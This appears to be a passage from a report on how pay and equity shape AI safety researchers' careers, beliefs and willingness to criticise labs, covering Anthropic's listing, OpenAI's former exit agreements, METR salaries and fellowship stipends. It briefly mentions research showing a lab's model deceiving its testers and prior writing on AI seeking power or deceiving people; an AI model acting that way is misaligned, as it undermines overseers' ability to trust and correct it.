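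Many of those who left Google kept working on self-driving vehicles. Chris Urmson, who had led the technical work, co-founded Aurora, and two other engineers founded Nuro. If safety researchers behave the same way, payouts could hurt a lab's safety team and help safety research elsewhere. Shazeer also went back to work after making a fortune. He reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars when Google paid about $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal with Character.AI, the start-up he had co-founded. He returned to Google and then moved to OpenAI about 20 months later.

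*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) provides stronger evidence about what happens when companies go public. Bernstein, who also co-wrote the study of inventors and falling house prices, compared American companies that applied to go public and went ahead with others that withdrew. A simple comparison would be misleading, because companies may go ahead just after a success that is hard to repeat. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each application. A fall in the index makes companies more likely to withdraw, but it shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of one company's research years later.

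Going public reduced citations per new patent by about 40%, while companies filed about as many patents as before. Bernstein estimates that inventors were 18% more likely to leave. Those who stayed also produced less-cited patents, so departures can't explain the whole decline. Companies offset some of the decline by hiring new inventors and buying other businesses.

Bernstein found a smaller decline in companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to remove. This suggests that part of the problem was managers who became cautious when they had to answer to the stock market, so inventors' new wealth may not have been the cause. Cautious managers give inventors a reason to leave, and shares they can sell make leaving easier.

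### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. At that price, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. At least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. Those 400 held at least $40 billion in total, so the other employees averaged at most $39 million, and recent hires may well have had far less.

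The figures depend heavily on the share price, which moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A $30 change in the share price changes the value of the average holding by about $16 million.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. At the offer price, someone with the average holding would get $4.4 million from the first sale and $15.4 million from the second, before tax. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day limit at 315 million shares for non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former staff combined. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them sold.

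Many employees can't sell or give away most of their Anthropic shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though the timing of the company's results could shorten both. More shares become available to some holders on 15 December, on two dates in January and on 2 February.

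Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing. No figures on departures since then have turned up, and two weeks of data would be too little to learn much from. Coxon resigned before the listing, for a different reason.

Bernstein's results and the Google car project tentatively suggest that more early employees than usual will leave during 2027, as they become able to sell their shares and their first grants finish vesting. The amounts are much larger than most inventors in Bernstein's study could have received, which should make leaving easier. However, Anthropic's managers may feel less pressure from the stock market. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board.

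It is harder to predict which safety researchers will leave. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the best place to reduce AI risk has good reason to stay, and no longer has to worry about money. Someone who would have preferred to work at a charity but had a family to support can now afford to move. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that many staff plan to buy family homes and help relatives. After that, they'll need a lab's salary much less.

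Amodei has also worried about the people who stay. Reports in August 2026 said he had warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money. Anthropic reportedly began asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI work for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question is a weak test of commitment, especially when some candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

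Anthropic's donation programme probably does more than salary to attract committed people. About half the staff take part. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge, so $1 million of shares becomes $4 million or $2 million for charity. Employees gain little from this unless they want to give.

High pay could also keep committed researchers at the lab. If a researcher's shares vest at $2 million a year and the company matches donations one for one, donating them all would pay for 20 charity researchers at $200,000 each. That researcher might reasonably stay and donate unless they think their own work at a charity would be worth more than that of 20 other people.

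### What lab pay does to other employers

Sanders and Schneier argue in Nature that extreme pay is bad for science. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, *How sky-high AI pay warps science*, they object that such pay discourages people from doing academic research, rests on a myth of the lone genius, and gives too much control to a few people. They want institutions to stop bidding up salaries and compete instead through the integrity of their missions and fair treatment of staff.

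Some pay packages probably reflect an exaggerated view of what one person can do, since research depends on colleagues and equipment. But if only one lab stopped competing on pay, it would risk losing staff to the others, and an agreement between companies to hold pay down would be legally dangerous in the United States. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's workers. Competing on mission is more realistic for a charity or university, which can't win on pay anyway.

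Some academics turn the labs down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Frazier (2026) explain why they stayed at Stanford and the University of Texas while friends and colleagues left. They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They also describe an attraction of the labs that a university could not offer even if it matched their salaries. Lab researchers use models months ahead of the public ones, and OpenAI's median researcher has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour.

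This access also matters to the argument that an experienced safety researcher does more good in a senior post outside the labs than in one more post inside them. The argument depends on who would otherwise do each job. Suppose the researcher would produce 10 units of useful work at either a lab or a charity. If the lab's next choice would produce 9 units and the charity's would produce 5, joining the lab adds 1 unit and joining the charity adds 5. Joining the lab would do more good only if its models and computing power made everyone's safety work there more than five times as useful.

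That standard is hard to meet, but some research may meet it, such as testing a model that no outsider can use. The case for the charity is stronger for work that needs independence or a public voice, or that outsiders can do with openly available models. It is also stronger if a senior person would train newcomers who otherwise wouldn't have a mentor. These are reasons for a charity to spend more on a few senior salaries than on small raises for everyone, at least when it has lost its preferred candidates to labs over pay.

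Lab wealth could eventually help pay those salaries. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, before the company's match. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would pay for 1,150 researchers for a year at $200,000 each. The 1% is a guess, since most of these employees have not yet chosen where to give. Pollard reports that global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive some of the money, and donors can leave it for years in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold gifts until the donor picks a charity. A charity that hired at lab-level salaries now, expecting these gifts, would be betting on both the share price and the donors' priorities.

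## Does lab pay change what safety researchers believe and work on?

After five years at a lab, a safety researcher may worry less about AI, work on different problems or no longer criticise the company. Each of these would be a kind of mission drift, and money could contribute in several ways. People can reason their way towards beliefs that suit whoever pays them, get used to a lab salary and fear losing it, choose topics their employer values, or keep their doubts to themselves.

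Lab and charity researchers could also differ for reasons other than the influence of pay. Suppose a survey found that safety researchers at labs put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average, while those at charities put it at 30%. The labs might have hired people who already believed 10% (a selection effect). Or their researchers might have joined believing 30%, seen unpublished evidence that safety methods work well, and sensibly changed their minds. Surveying the same people before and after they joined, including those who later quit, would rule out the first explanation, but it wouldn't show whether evidence or money had changed their minds.

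To find out whether pay changes what safety researchers believe or work on, someone would have to compare people who saw the same evidence but stood to gain different amounts. Stock grants could make this possible. Two similar researchers might join the same team with grants worth the same when they join, one just before the share price doubles and the other just after. The first would then have about twice as much money at stake. If the first also becomes much less willing than the second to delay a new model, money is a likely reason.

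### Taking a side

In one experiment on fairness, people imagined that they and someone else had done the same job, one in seven hours and the other in ten, and that the person who worked seven hours got $25. People who imagined working ten hours thought they should get $35.24 on average, while people who imagined working seven thought the other person should get $30.29. Equal hourly pay ($35.71) and equal pay for the job ($25) are both defensible, and people leaned towards the principle that favoured them.

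In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review their own experiments on the same bias. Students played either an injured motorcyclist or the driver in a real lawsuit over $100,000. Both sides read the same evidence, guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and tried to agree on a settlement. When students knew their role before reading the evidence, motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 more than drivers, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

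The students seem to have read the evidence differently once they had a side. This is some reason for researchers to work out their views on AI risk before joining a lab, though they will keep seeing new evidence there. In another of the experiments, students who had to list the weaknesses of their own case failed to settle in only 4% of cases, compared with 35% for the others. A lab could ask staff to write the best case against releasing a model before they vote on it.

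Auditors are a closer parallel, because they are paid by the company they audit. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which students read identical information about a company for sale, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. The students then privately estimated the company's true value and were rewarded for accuracy. The seller's auditors gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyer's auditors did. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman conclude from such results that people believe their own biased judgements. If so, a researcher who sincerely says that a model is safe may still be biased.

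Bazerman and colleagues also gave 139 professional auditors ambiguous cases. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. Experience didn't prevent this bias, which appeared even though the client was imaginary. The result weakens the case against high pay, because it suggests that a lab could bias its researchers just by making them feel part of the team. Cutting their salaries would not remove that bias. A charity could bias its staff the other way, especially if its donors and everyone in the office believe that disaster is likely.

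Small biases can add up over a career. Suppose a researcher starts with probability $p_0$ that a type of model is dangerous, and then sees $a$ alarming results, each of which should double the odds, and $r$ reassuring ones, each of which should halve them. If the researcher gives alarming results only a fraction $w$ of their proper weight, the final probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times 2^{\,wa-r}$$

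Someone who starts at 30% and sees five results of each kind should still be at 30%. Instead, they end up at about 18% if $w$ is 0.8, and at 7% if $w$ is 0.5. They have looked at every result and may not remember dismissing any. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this sort of process moral seduction and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far it has compromised them.

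This model also suggests a test in which lab researchers and people with no stake in the lab state in advance how much a given result should change their minds. If lab staff react as strongly as outsiders to good news but less strongly to bad news, better information doesn't explain the difference.

The experiments lasted about an hour and put people on one side of a negotiation or an audit. Most safety researchers have no such role, and many are paid to find faults in the company's models. The experiments are most relevant to researchers who judge whether a model is safe enough to release, because a delay could cost the company money and their colleagues may be impatient.

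### Industry money and the choice of topic

Medicine has much better data than AI on what happens when companies pay for research. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed research comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the gap.

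The gap can be far larger when authors have more room for interpretation. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking in 1998. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. But tobacco companies may have chosen authors who already agreed with them, so the difference doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind.

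A 1992 study by James Orlowski and Leon Wateska compared drug use at one hospital before and after companies took some of its doctors on free trips to resorts for symposia. Average use of one of the drugs rose from 81 units to 272, although most of the doctors had said that the trip wouldn't influence them. What they learned at the symposium, rather than the free trip, may have persuaded them. Still, the study is a good reason not to rely on people's assurances that money doesn't affect them.

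A salaried researcher depends on a lab much more than those doctors depended on a drug company. However, a favourable result is harder to define in AI safety. A paper showing that a lab's model deceives its testers can help the author's career and even the lab's reputation for openness. Companies may therefore influence what safety researchers study more than what they conclude.

Lab pay could make safety research less original. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that labs' safety efforts sometimes conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. A researcher who wants a promotion has a reason to prefer work that helps with the next release, such as stopping a model from refusing harmless requests. Another researcher may do the same work because they think it reduces risk.

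Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether a researcher chose a topic because of a job or because of the arguments for it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, where he wrote about how advanced AI could seek power or deceive people. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explains that he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the written principles that describe it. He acknowledges an important objection, that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their principles, however well written, but he thought the work was worth trying and suited his skills. Anthropic had a job for him on this topic, but he also gave reasons for working on it that anyone can check.

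The best test would compare what researchers work on before, during and after their time at a lab. If they return to their old topics when they leave, the lab probably changed their work without changing their beliefs about what matters. If they keep the new topics at a charity that lets them choose, either they have learned something or their judgement has drifted. It would also help to ask lab staff each year what they would study with a year's funding and no manager.

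### Getting used to the money

People can also become less willing to leave a lab even if their views about AI stay the same. Suppose a researcher spends $100,000 a year and could earn $150,000 at a charity, so they can afford to move whenever they like. After several years at a lab, they have saved $1.2 million, but they have a larger mortgage and spend $400,000 a year. At the charity they would fall short by $250,000 a year, ignoring tax, and their savings would last less than five years. Unless they are willing to cut their spending, they are less free to leave than before, even though they are much richer.

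Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has asked how much wealth would be enough for someone to leave. It would be useful for researchers to write down their answer before joining a lab. Someone who says $2 million at first, then $10 million once they have $2 million, has probably got used to having more or become afraid of losing it. A researcher who stays because the lab is the best place to reduce risk should instead answer that they would stay for a charity's salary too.

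Shares can give someone a financial stake in a lab even after they leave. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company and was still worrying about his vested OpenAI shares, which he couldn't sell and which made up a huge proportion of his net worth. Ho suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. A charity that hires from a lab may therefore get a researcher who would lose money if the charity's work hurt the lab's share price.

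Promising the shares to charity does not fully solve this problem. With Anthropic's three-for-one match, a 10% fall in the price of $1 million of pledged shares costs the employee's chosen charities $400,000. The employee no longer has a selfish reason to protect the share price, but an altruistic reason could bias them just as much. This bias might even be harder to notice, because wanting more money for malaria nets or AI safety doesn't feel like greed.

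### The price of speaking

OpenAI is the clearest case of a lab using pay to discourage criticism. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing staff faced an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or admitting that the agreement existed. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned.

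Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Leaked documents suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also promised to remove the ban on criticism from those papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)).

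Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had already refused to sign. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's later promise should have protected this equity, so he may have kept it, but he expected to lose it when he refused.

By those figures, Kokotajlo's family would have had about $350,000 left. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of wealth is worth the same, that is a loss of 1.90. A colleague with $20 million who gave up $2 million would lose only 0.11, so the threat would have been about 18 times as severe for Kokotajlo. A lab that makes its staff very wealthy may give them more reason to protect its share price, but it also makes it easier for them to bear the consequences of speaking out.

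One way to detect this kind of silence is to check whether people say more once they have less to lose by speaking. In June 2024, soon after OpenAI dropped the terms, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees wrote in a public letter that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for protection for staff who warn the public. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a court to consider their brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its original mission (Fortune, 2025).

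These cases suggest that the old terms had kept some people quiet, but they don't prove it. Kokotajlo was willing to speak before the change, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave the 12 former employees an occasion to speak. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also remained in place. They can legitimately protect trade secrets and personal data, but a researcher who isn't sure what they cover may say nothing.

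### A letter that the bosses signed

In July 2026, many more lab employees spoke publicly by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this progress. akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list on the day of publication, counted 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison.

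The letter is strong evidence against the idea that lab pay makes everyone deny the danger, since Anthropic's employees signed in the largest numbers when they were months away from a very lucrative listing. But it is much weaker evidence about whether staff feel free to criticise their employers, because those who signed were often agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI's own statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepted that the world might one day need to slow AI development.

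The signers also did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much they disagreed in their comments. One Google researcher thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but still preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. The proposal also threatened shareholders less than it might seem, because a slowdown that applies to every lab keeps the leading labs ahead, while a lab that stops alone can lose customers to its rivals.

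Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, did not give their names. Some may have feared harassment or worried about their immigration status, but a quarter is still a large share for a letter with such powerful supporters. A letter asking one lab to cancel its next model would be a much better test, especially if staff could sign either by name or anonymously.

Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee in July and resigned over safety in September. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety had worked at their labs for years and had presumably kept vested shares.

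Coxon said that many who stayed were resigned to the race between labs and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, surveys about the chance of catastrophe could miss the most important change in researchers' beliefs. A researcher might put that chance at 30% for ten years while coming to believe that nobody can slow the race and that quitting would achieve nothing. Those beliefs make it easier to stay in a well-paid job, but they could also be true.

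### Join, stay or leave

Carlsmith gives the most detailed case for joining a lab despite these risks. He thinks labs are unusually well placed to set good standards for testing dangerous models, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He also wanted to see how his ideas about alignment worked in practice. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, but he didn't think his decision to join depended on that, because a safety researcher could do good even at a harmful company.

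He considered the danger serious. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needed its approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke for himself, though he would tell the company informally about planned writing on AI. These terms are much better than those in OpenAI's old exit agreement, but he recognised that social pressure could still affect what he wrote.

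Carlsmith planned to keep in touch with people who held other views, and to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A commenter on his post asked why someone who would help evaluate Claude should hold equity at all. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family, but said he might give them up later.

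An Anthropic employee replied that equity had hardly any effect on his decisions, and that he couldn't recall thinking about it when he argued for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the experiments with auditors support this. But the employee also thought that his friends, his status and his wish not to hurt people's feelings biased him much more than his shares did, which the same experiments also make plausible.

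Labs could test this by paying some safety staff entirely in cash, with the same total value, and comparing their judgements with those of colleagues who hold shares. Carlsmith raised the idea of cash pay for safety staff but was unsure which policy would be best. Staff paid in cash would still have a salary to protect, but its value wouldn't fall each time they delayed a release. Paying safety staff less than other staff would also reduce the conflict of interest, but it would push researchers who care about both safety and money towards building more capable models.

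Carlsmith published his views before he joined, so his later views can be compared with them. His name was on the July 2026 letter eight months after he started, which suggests he was still worried. But the letter was much milder than his earlier writing, so it can't show whether his estimate of the risk had changed. Before they join, other researchers could make this comparison easier by publishing a probability for the risk and a list of what would make them quit, then updating both every year.

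Bengio came to the opposite conclusion, and in October 2026 he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He granted that they have access to far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He also admitted that he had ignored warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. He was a university professor, so people can reason this way without a lab salary. He also now has a stake in the researchers' decision, since he runs LawZero, a safety charity that wants to hire them.

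Whether a researcher should follow this advice depends partly on how much their work needs the access a lab provides and on who would replace them. If many followed it, the share of labs' safety researchers who are very worried could also fall, which Bengio wouldn't want. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom are very worried, and 20 of those 30 leave. Only 10 of the remaining 80 are very worried, so the share has fallen from 30% to 12.5% without anyone changing their mind. The 20 who left can criticise the lab more freely and work on whatever they think matters most, but they no longer have a say in whether the lab releases its next model.

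## How do safety organisations and fellowships pay, and what would the evidence change?

A researcher who leaves an AI lab over safety concerns may not have to take a large pay cut. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a charity in Berkeley that tests what new AI models can do, offers base salaries similar to the labs'. Other safety organisations generally seem to pay less, and fellowship stipends range from about $65,000 to $200,000 a year at full-time rates.

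### METR's salaries

In 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and it advertised one other role at up to $555,000. In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed a range of $250,000 to $450,000. By June, METR (2026) had raised the range to between $285,548 and $503,116, and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. In August, METR offered up to $578,583 for someone to investigate incidents involving AI systems.

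METR's minimum pay for research jobs is 81% higher than its 2024 minimum for research scientists, and its maximum is 38% higher. This comparison is rough because METR has since merged its research jobs into one listing.

The work also changed as the salary rose. In March, METR wanted people who could find useful ways to think about confusing questions. By June, it was mainly hiring people to run and improve its existing tests, which it said required engineering and research execution much more than research science. The $503,000 maximum is therefore a poor guide to what a charity must pay for original ideas.

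METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. This seems accurate, judging by the salaries Anthropic advertises for senior engineers, but METR has no shares to offer.

METR still can't find enough people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that it can raise the money it needs but is limited by the supply of people. METR had 35 staff, and Barnes wanted many times more. METR also called hiring its central constraint in an undated and probably earlier fundraising appeal, but added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

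Barnes's statement shows only that too few suitable people come at current salaries, and higher pay might still attract more. One possible reason for the shortage is that lab researchers would have to give up their shares. A researcher whose shares vest at $2.5 million a year would lose nearly all of that income by moving to METR, and another $100,000 of salary would hardly matter. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that its pay is close to the companies' but without the shares, and that more lab staff might join if governments set clear rules for testing AI. The other possible reason is that very few people have the skills. If so, higher pay would mostly move them between employers.

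METR's hiring in 2027 should provide some evidence about which explanation is right. If shares are the main obstacle, METR should find it easier to hire from Anthropic once staff there can sell their shares, even if METR's salaries stay the same. But METR won't be able to use that wealth to pay its staff because, according to 金融界, it no longer accepts money from the leading AI companies or their employees.

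Some people move anyway, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR in the summer of 2026. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety. METR's salaries may have made the move easier, but one person's account can't show whether they did.

High pay at one charity can also take people from another. In an online discussion, a critic recognised about half of METR's staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought they would probably have worked on something similar anyway. Barnes said she tries not to draw people from other good work, and disputed that METR had seriously reduced the supply of technical safety researchers. If a $400,000 salary moves someone from one safety charity to another, the field gains only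 the difference between what they would achieve at each.

### Other charities and the UK institute

American charities must report the pay of some staff in their annual tax returns. Ryan Kidd of MATS used these returns to collect salaries from 2019 to 2023 at AI safety and effective altruism organisations. The most common pay in 2023 was around $178,000. Kidd also found that organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs, and suspected this was mainly because some had more funding.

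These figures probably overstate typical pay. A charity's tax return has to list its directors, officers and key employees, but only the five highest-paid of its other staff who earn more than $100,000. Suppose a charity pays its director $250,000, five senior researchers $220,000 each and fifteen junior researchers $130,000 each. Its tax return would list only the director and the senior researchers, giving a median salary of $220,000, although the median for all staff is $130,000.

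The reported salaries follow a smooth, familiar curve, but its shape doesn't show how many people the charities left out. Kidd thought the curve meant that the missing salaries made little difference. The data also mix safety charities with other organisations and end before the largest increases in lab pay.

The UK AI Security Institute has paid much less than METR. In 2025, it advertised most technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. Even the top of that range, roughly $190,000, is well below METR's current minimum, though the institute also contributes generously to pensions. Government researchers also get a direct role in advising the state on AI, which few charities can offer.

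Ai2, a non-profit outside AI safety, pays similar amounts. Its *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo* advertises a base salary of $174,240 to $261,360, plus bonuses, for work on open AI models in Seattle. METR therefore seems unusual among non-profit employers, so an organisation paying $150,000 might still gain from raising salaries even though METR has difficulty hiring.

### What fellowships pay

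Fellowship stipends vary even more than salaries. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which gives people four months to work on a safety project with a mentor from the company, paid $2,100 a week when it began. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week to the groups that started in May and July 2026, an increase of 83%, and the terms Anthropic advertised in July were the same. The other figures in this table come mostly from Larkin, converted to a yearly rate for comparison:

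| Programme | Length | Pay at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £60,000 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $65,000 |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $100,800 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $200,200 |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 |
| Anthropic's residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | £265,000 to £375,000 |

MATS also provides meals and either housing or money for it, which narrows the pay gap with Anthropic. The two residencies are for more experienced people. The MATS Residency pays researchers to pursue their own long-term plans, while Anthropic's is for people who have led ambitious technical work elsewhere and will join a defined project (Anthropic, 2026).

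Fellowships attract plenty of applicants. Larkin reports that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, and by one estimate 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety fellowships in 2026. Hiring managers say it is much harder to find experienced researchers who can work alone and supervise newcomers. A larger stipend for beginners would do little to fix that shortage. It might help a mid-career researcher with a mortgage switch fields, but a residency with a proper salary does this more directly.

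Anthropic reports that more than 80% of its fellows produced papers and more than 40% received full-time job offers from the company. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field.

None of these figures can show the effect of the stipend. Anyone who gets one of the few places might well have written a paper or found a safety job without it, and fellows receive mentoring, computing power and introductions as well as money. Comparing fellows who only just got in with applicants who nearly did would reduce much of the bias from selection, but it would measure the effect of the whole programme rather than of the stipend alone.

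Comparing Anthropic's fellows before and after the stipend rose wouldn't work well either, because the company became much better known over the same period and AI made it easier to write both code and papers. The number of papers doesn't measure their originality, and the number of job offers also depends on how many jobs the company needs to fill. The 80% figure may describe fellows who received the lower stipend, because Anthropic's earlier advertisement attributed it to "previous cohorts" and the July one attributed it to one earlier cohort.

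For many fellows, the chance of a job is probably a stronger incentive than the stipend. Four months at $3,850 a week comes to about $67,000. Suppose a lab job would be worth $500,000 more than a fellow's next best option over two years, and a conventional project would raise the chance of an offer from 40% to 50%. Choosing the conventional project would be worth $50,000 on average, about three quarters of the stipend. A fellowship could therefore pay everyone a fixed stipend, as the evidence on motivation would suggest, and still give them a strong financial reason to avoid unconventional projects.

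### Salaries and computing power

A safety organisation can also spend money on the resources its researchers use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, more than METR's maximum researcher salary in June. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that daily use by OpenAI's heaviest users was as high as $23,000.

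These figures are also rising very fast. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), and Emberson estimates that coding-agent use at OpenAI was doubling roughly every month. Any fixed computing budget could soon look small, although falling prices may offset some of the growth in use.

Fellows get much less for computing than OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $700 per working day, which is nearly as much as the stipend. MATS provides $2,000 a week, or $400 per working day. These budgets may also have to cover chip rental for experiments, while OpenAI's figure covers only its researchers' use of AI agents.

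OpenAI's figure shows how far a charity could fall behind if it spent its whole budget on salaries. It doesn't show that a charity needs to spend $2,400 a day on each researcher, because OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, and people who can use something freely will use some of it on things of little value. Still, a $100,000 raise may make a researcher happier to stay, but the same amount spent on computing would let them run about $400 of AI agents every working day.

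Computing power may help with originality in particular. Paying for quantity worked in Sarrazin's word game because extra ideas took little time. If AI agents can test a rough idea in an afternoon, a researcher can try more ideas that will probably fail. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing researchers who received extra computing with similar researchers who received extra pay.

Donated computing can compromise a charity's independence, much as shares can bias a lab's staff. Ottenheimer (2026) complains in *METR DFIR Role* that METR used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's own models, and that OpenAI could remove passages from the report. Three METR staff spent six days at OpenAI. Even at METR's maximum researcher salary, those 18 days of work would have cost only about $36,000, though they must also have spent time writing. When computing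 costs so much more than staff, a charity that refuses a lab's cash but accepts its credits still depends heavily on the lab.

### What an organisation could change

There is fairly good evidence for raising base salaries until researchers feel financially secure. The best evidence is that inventors who lost much of the value of their homes went on to produce less valuable inventions. In a Mexican experiment that assigned wages at random, higher wages also attracted more able applicants. There is only weak evidence that raising salaries from a comfortable level to what AI labs pay makes research more original. A raise would probably do more good at a fellowship that pays $65,000 a year than at METR, at least for fellows with families or debts. An organisation that already pays well should keep its largest offers for people it would otherwise lose.

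Individual bonuses make more sense for some safety jobs than for others. Randomised experiments show that performance pay can improve creative work when people know what will count as success. People know this more often in METR's current engineering jobs than in an open-ended search for new dangers. But the experiments mostly lasted hours, and an engineer rushing to earn a bonus might overlook a bug. For open-ended research, the evidence weakly favours a salary without bonuses.

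Payment per paper is the easiest option to reject. Chinese companies that paid employees for patents got more of them, but many were less inventive. This evidence comes from real jobs, so it is more relevant than most laboratory experiments. None of the fellowships in the table advertises a payment per paper. But fellows who are expected to produce a paper within four months, and may be offered jobs if they do well, have a similar reason to choose a project they can finish in time. A programme could reduce this pressure by accepting a well-documented failure as a final result and telling fellows so on the first day.

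Some of the best evidence from working scientists supports longer funding. Howard Hughes investigators, who had five years of flexible funding, wrote more highly cited papers. The study wasn't randomised, so it is moderate evidence at best, and the benefit took longer to appear than any programme in the table lasts. For a charity with a fixed budget, a longer contract is still probably better for original work than a higher salary, provided the researcher accepts the offer.

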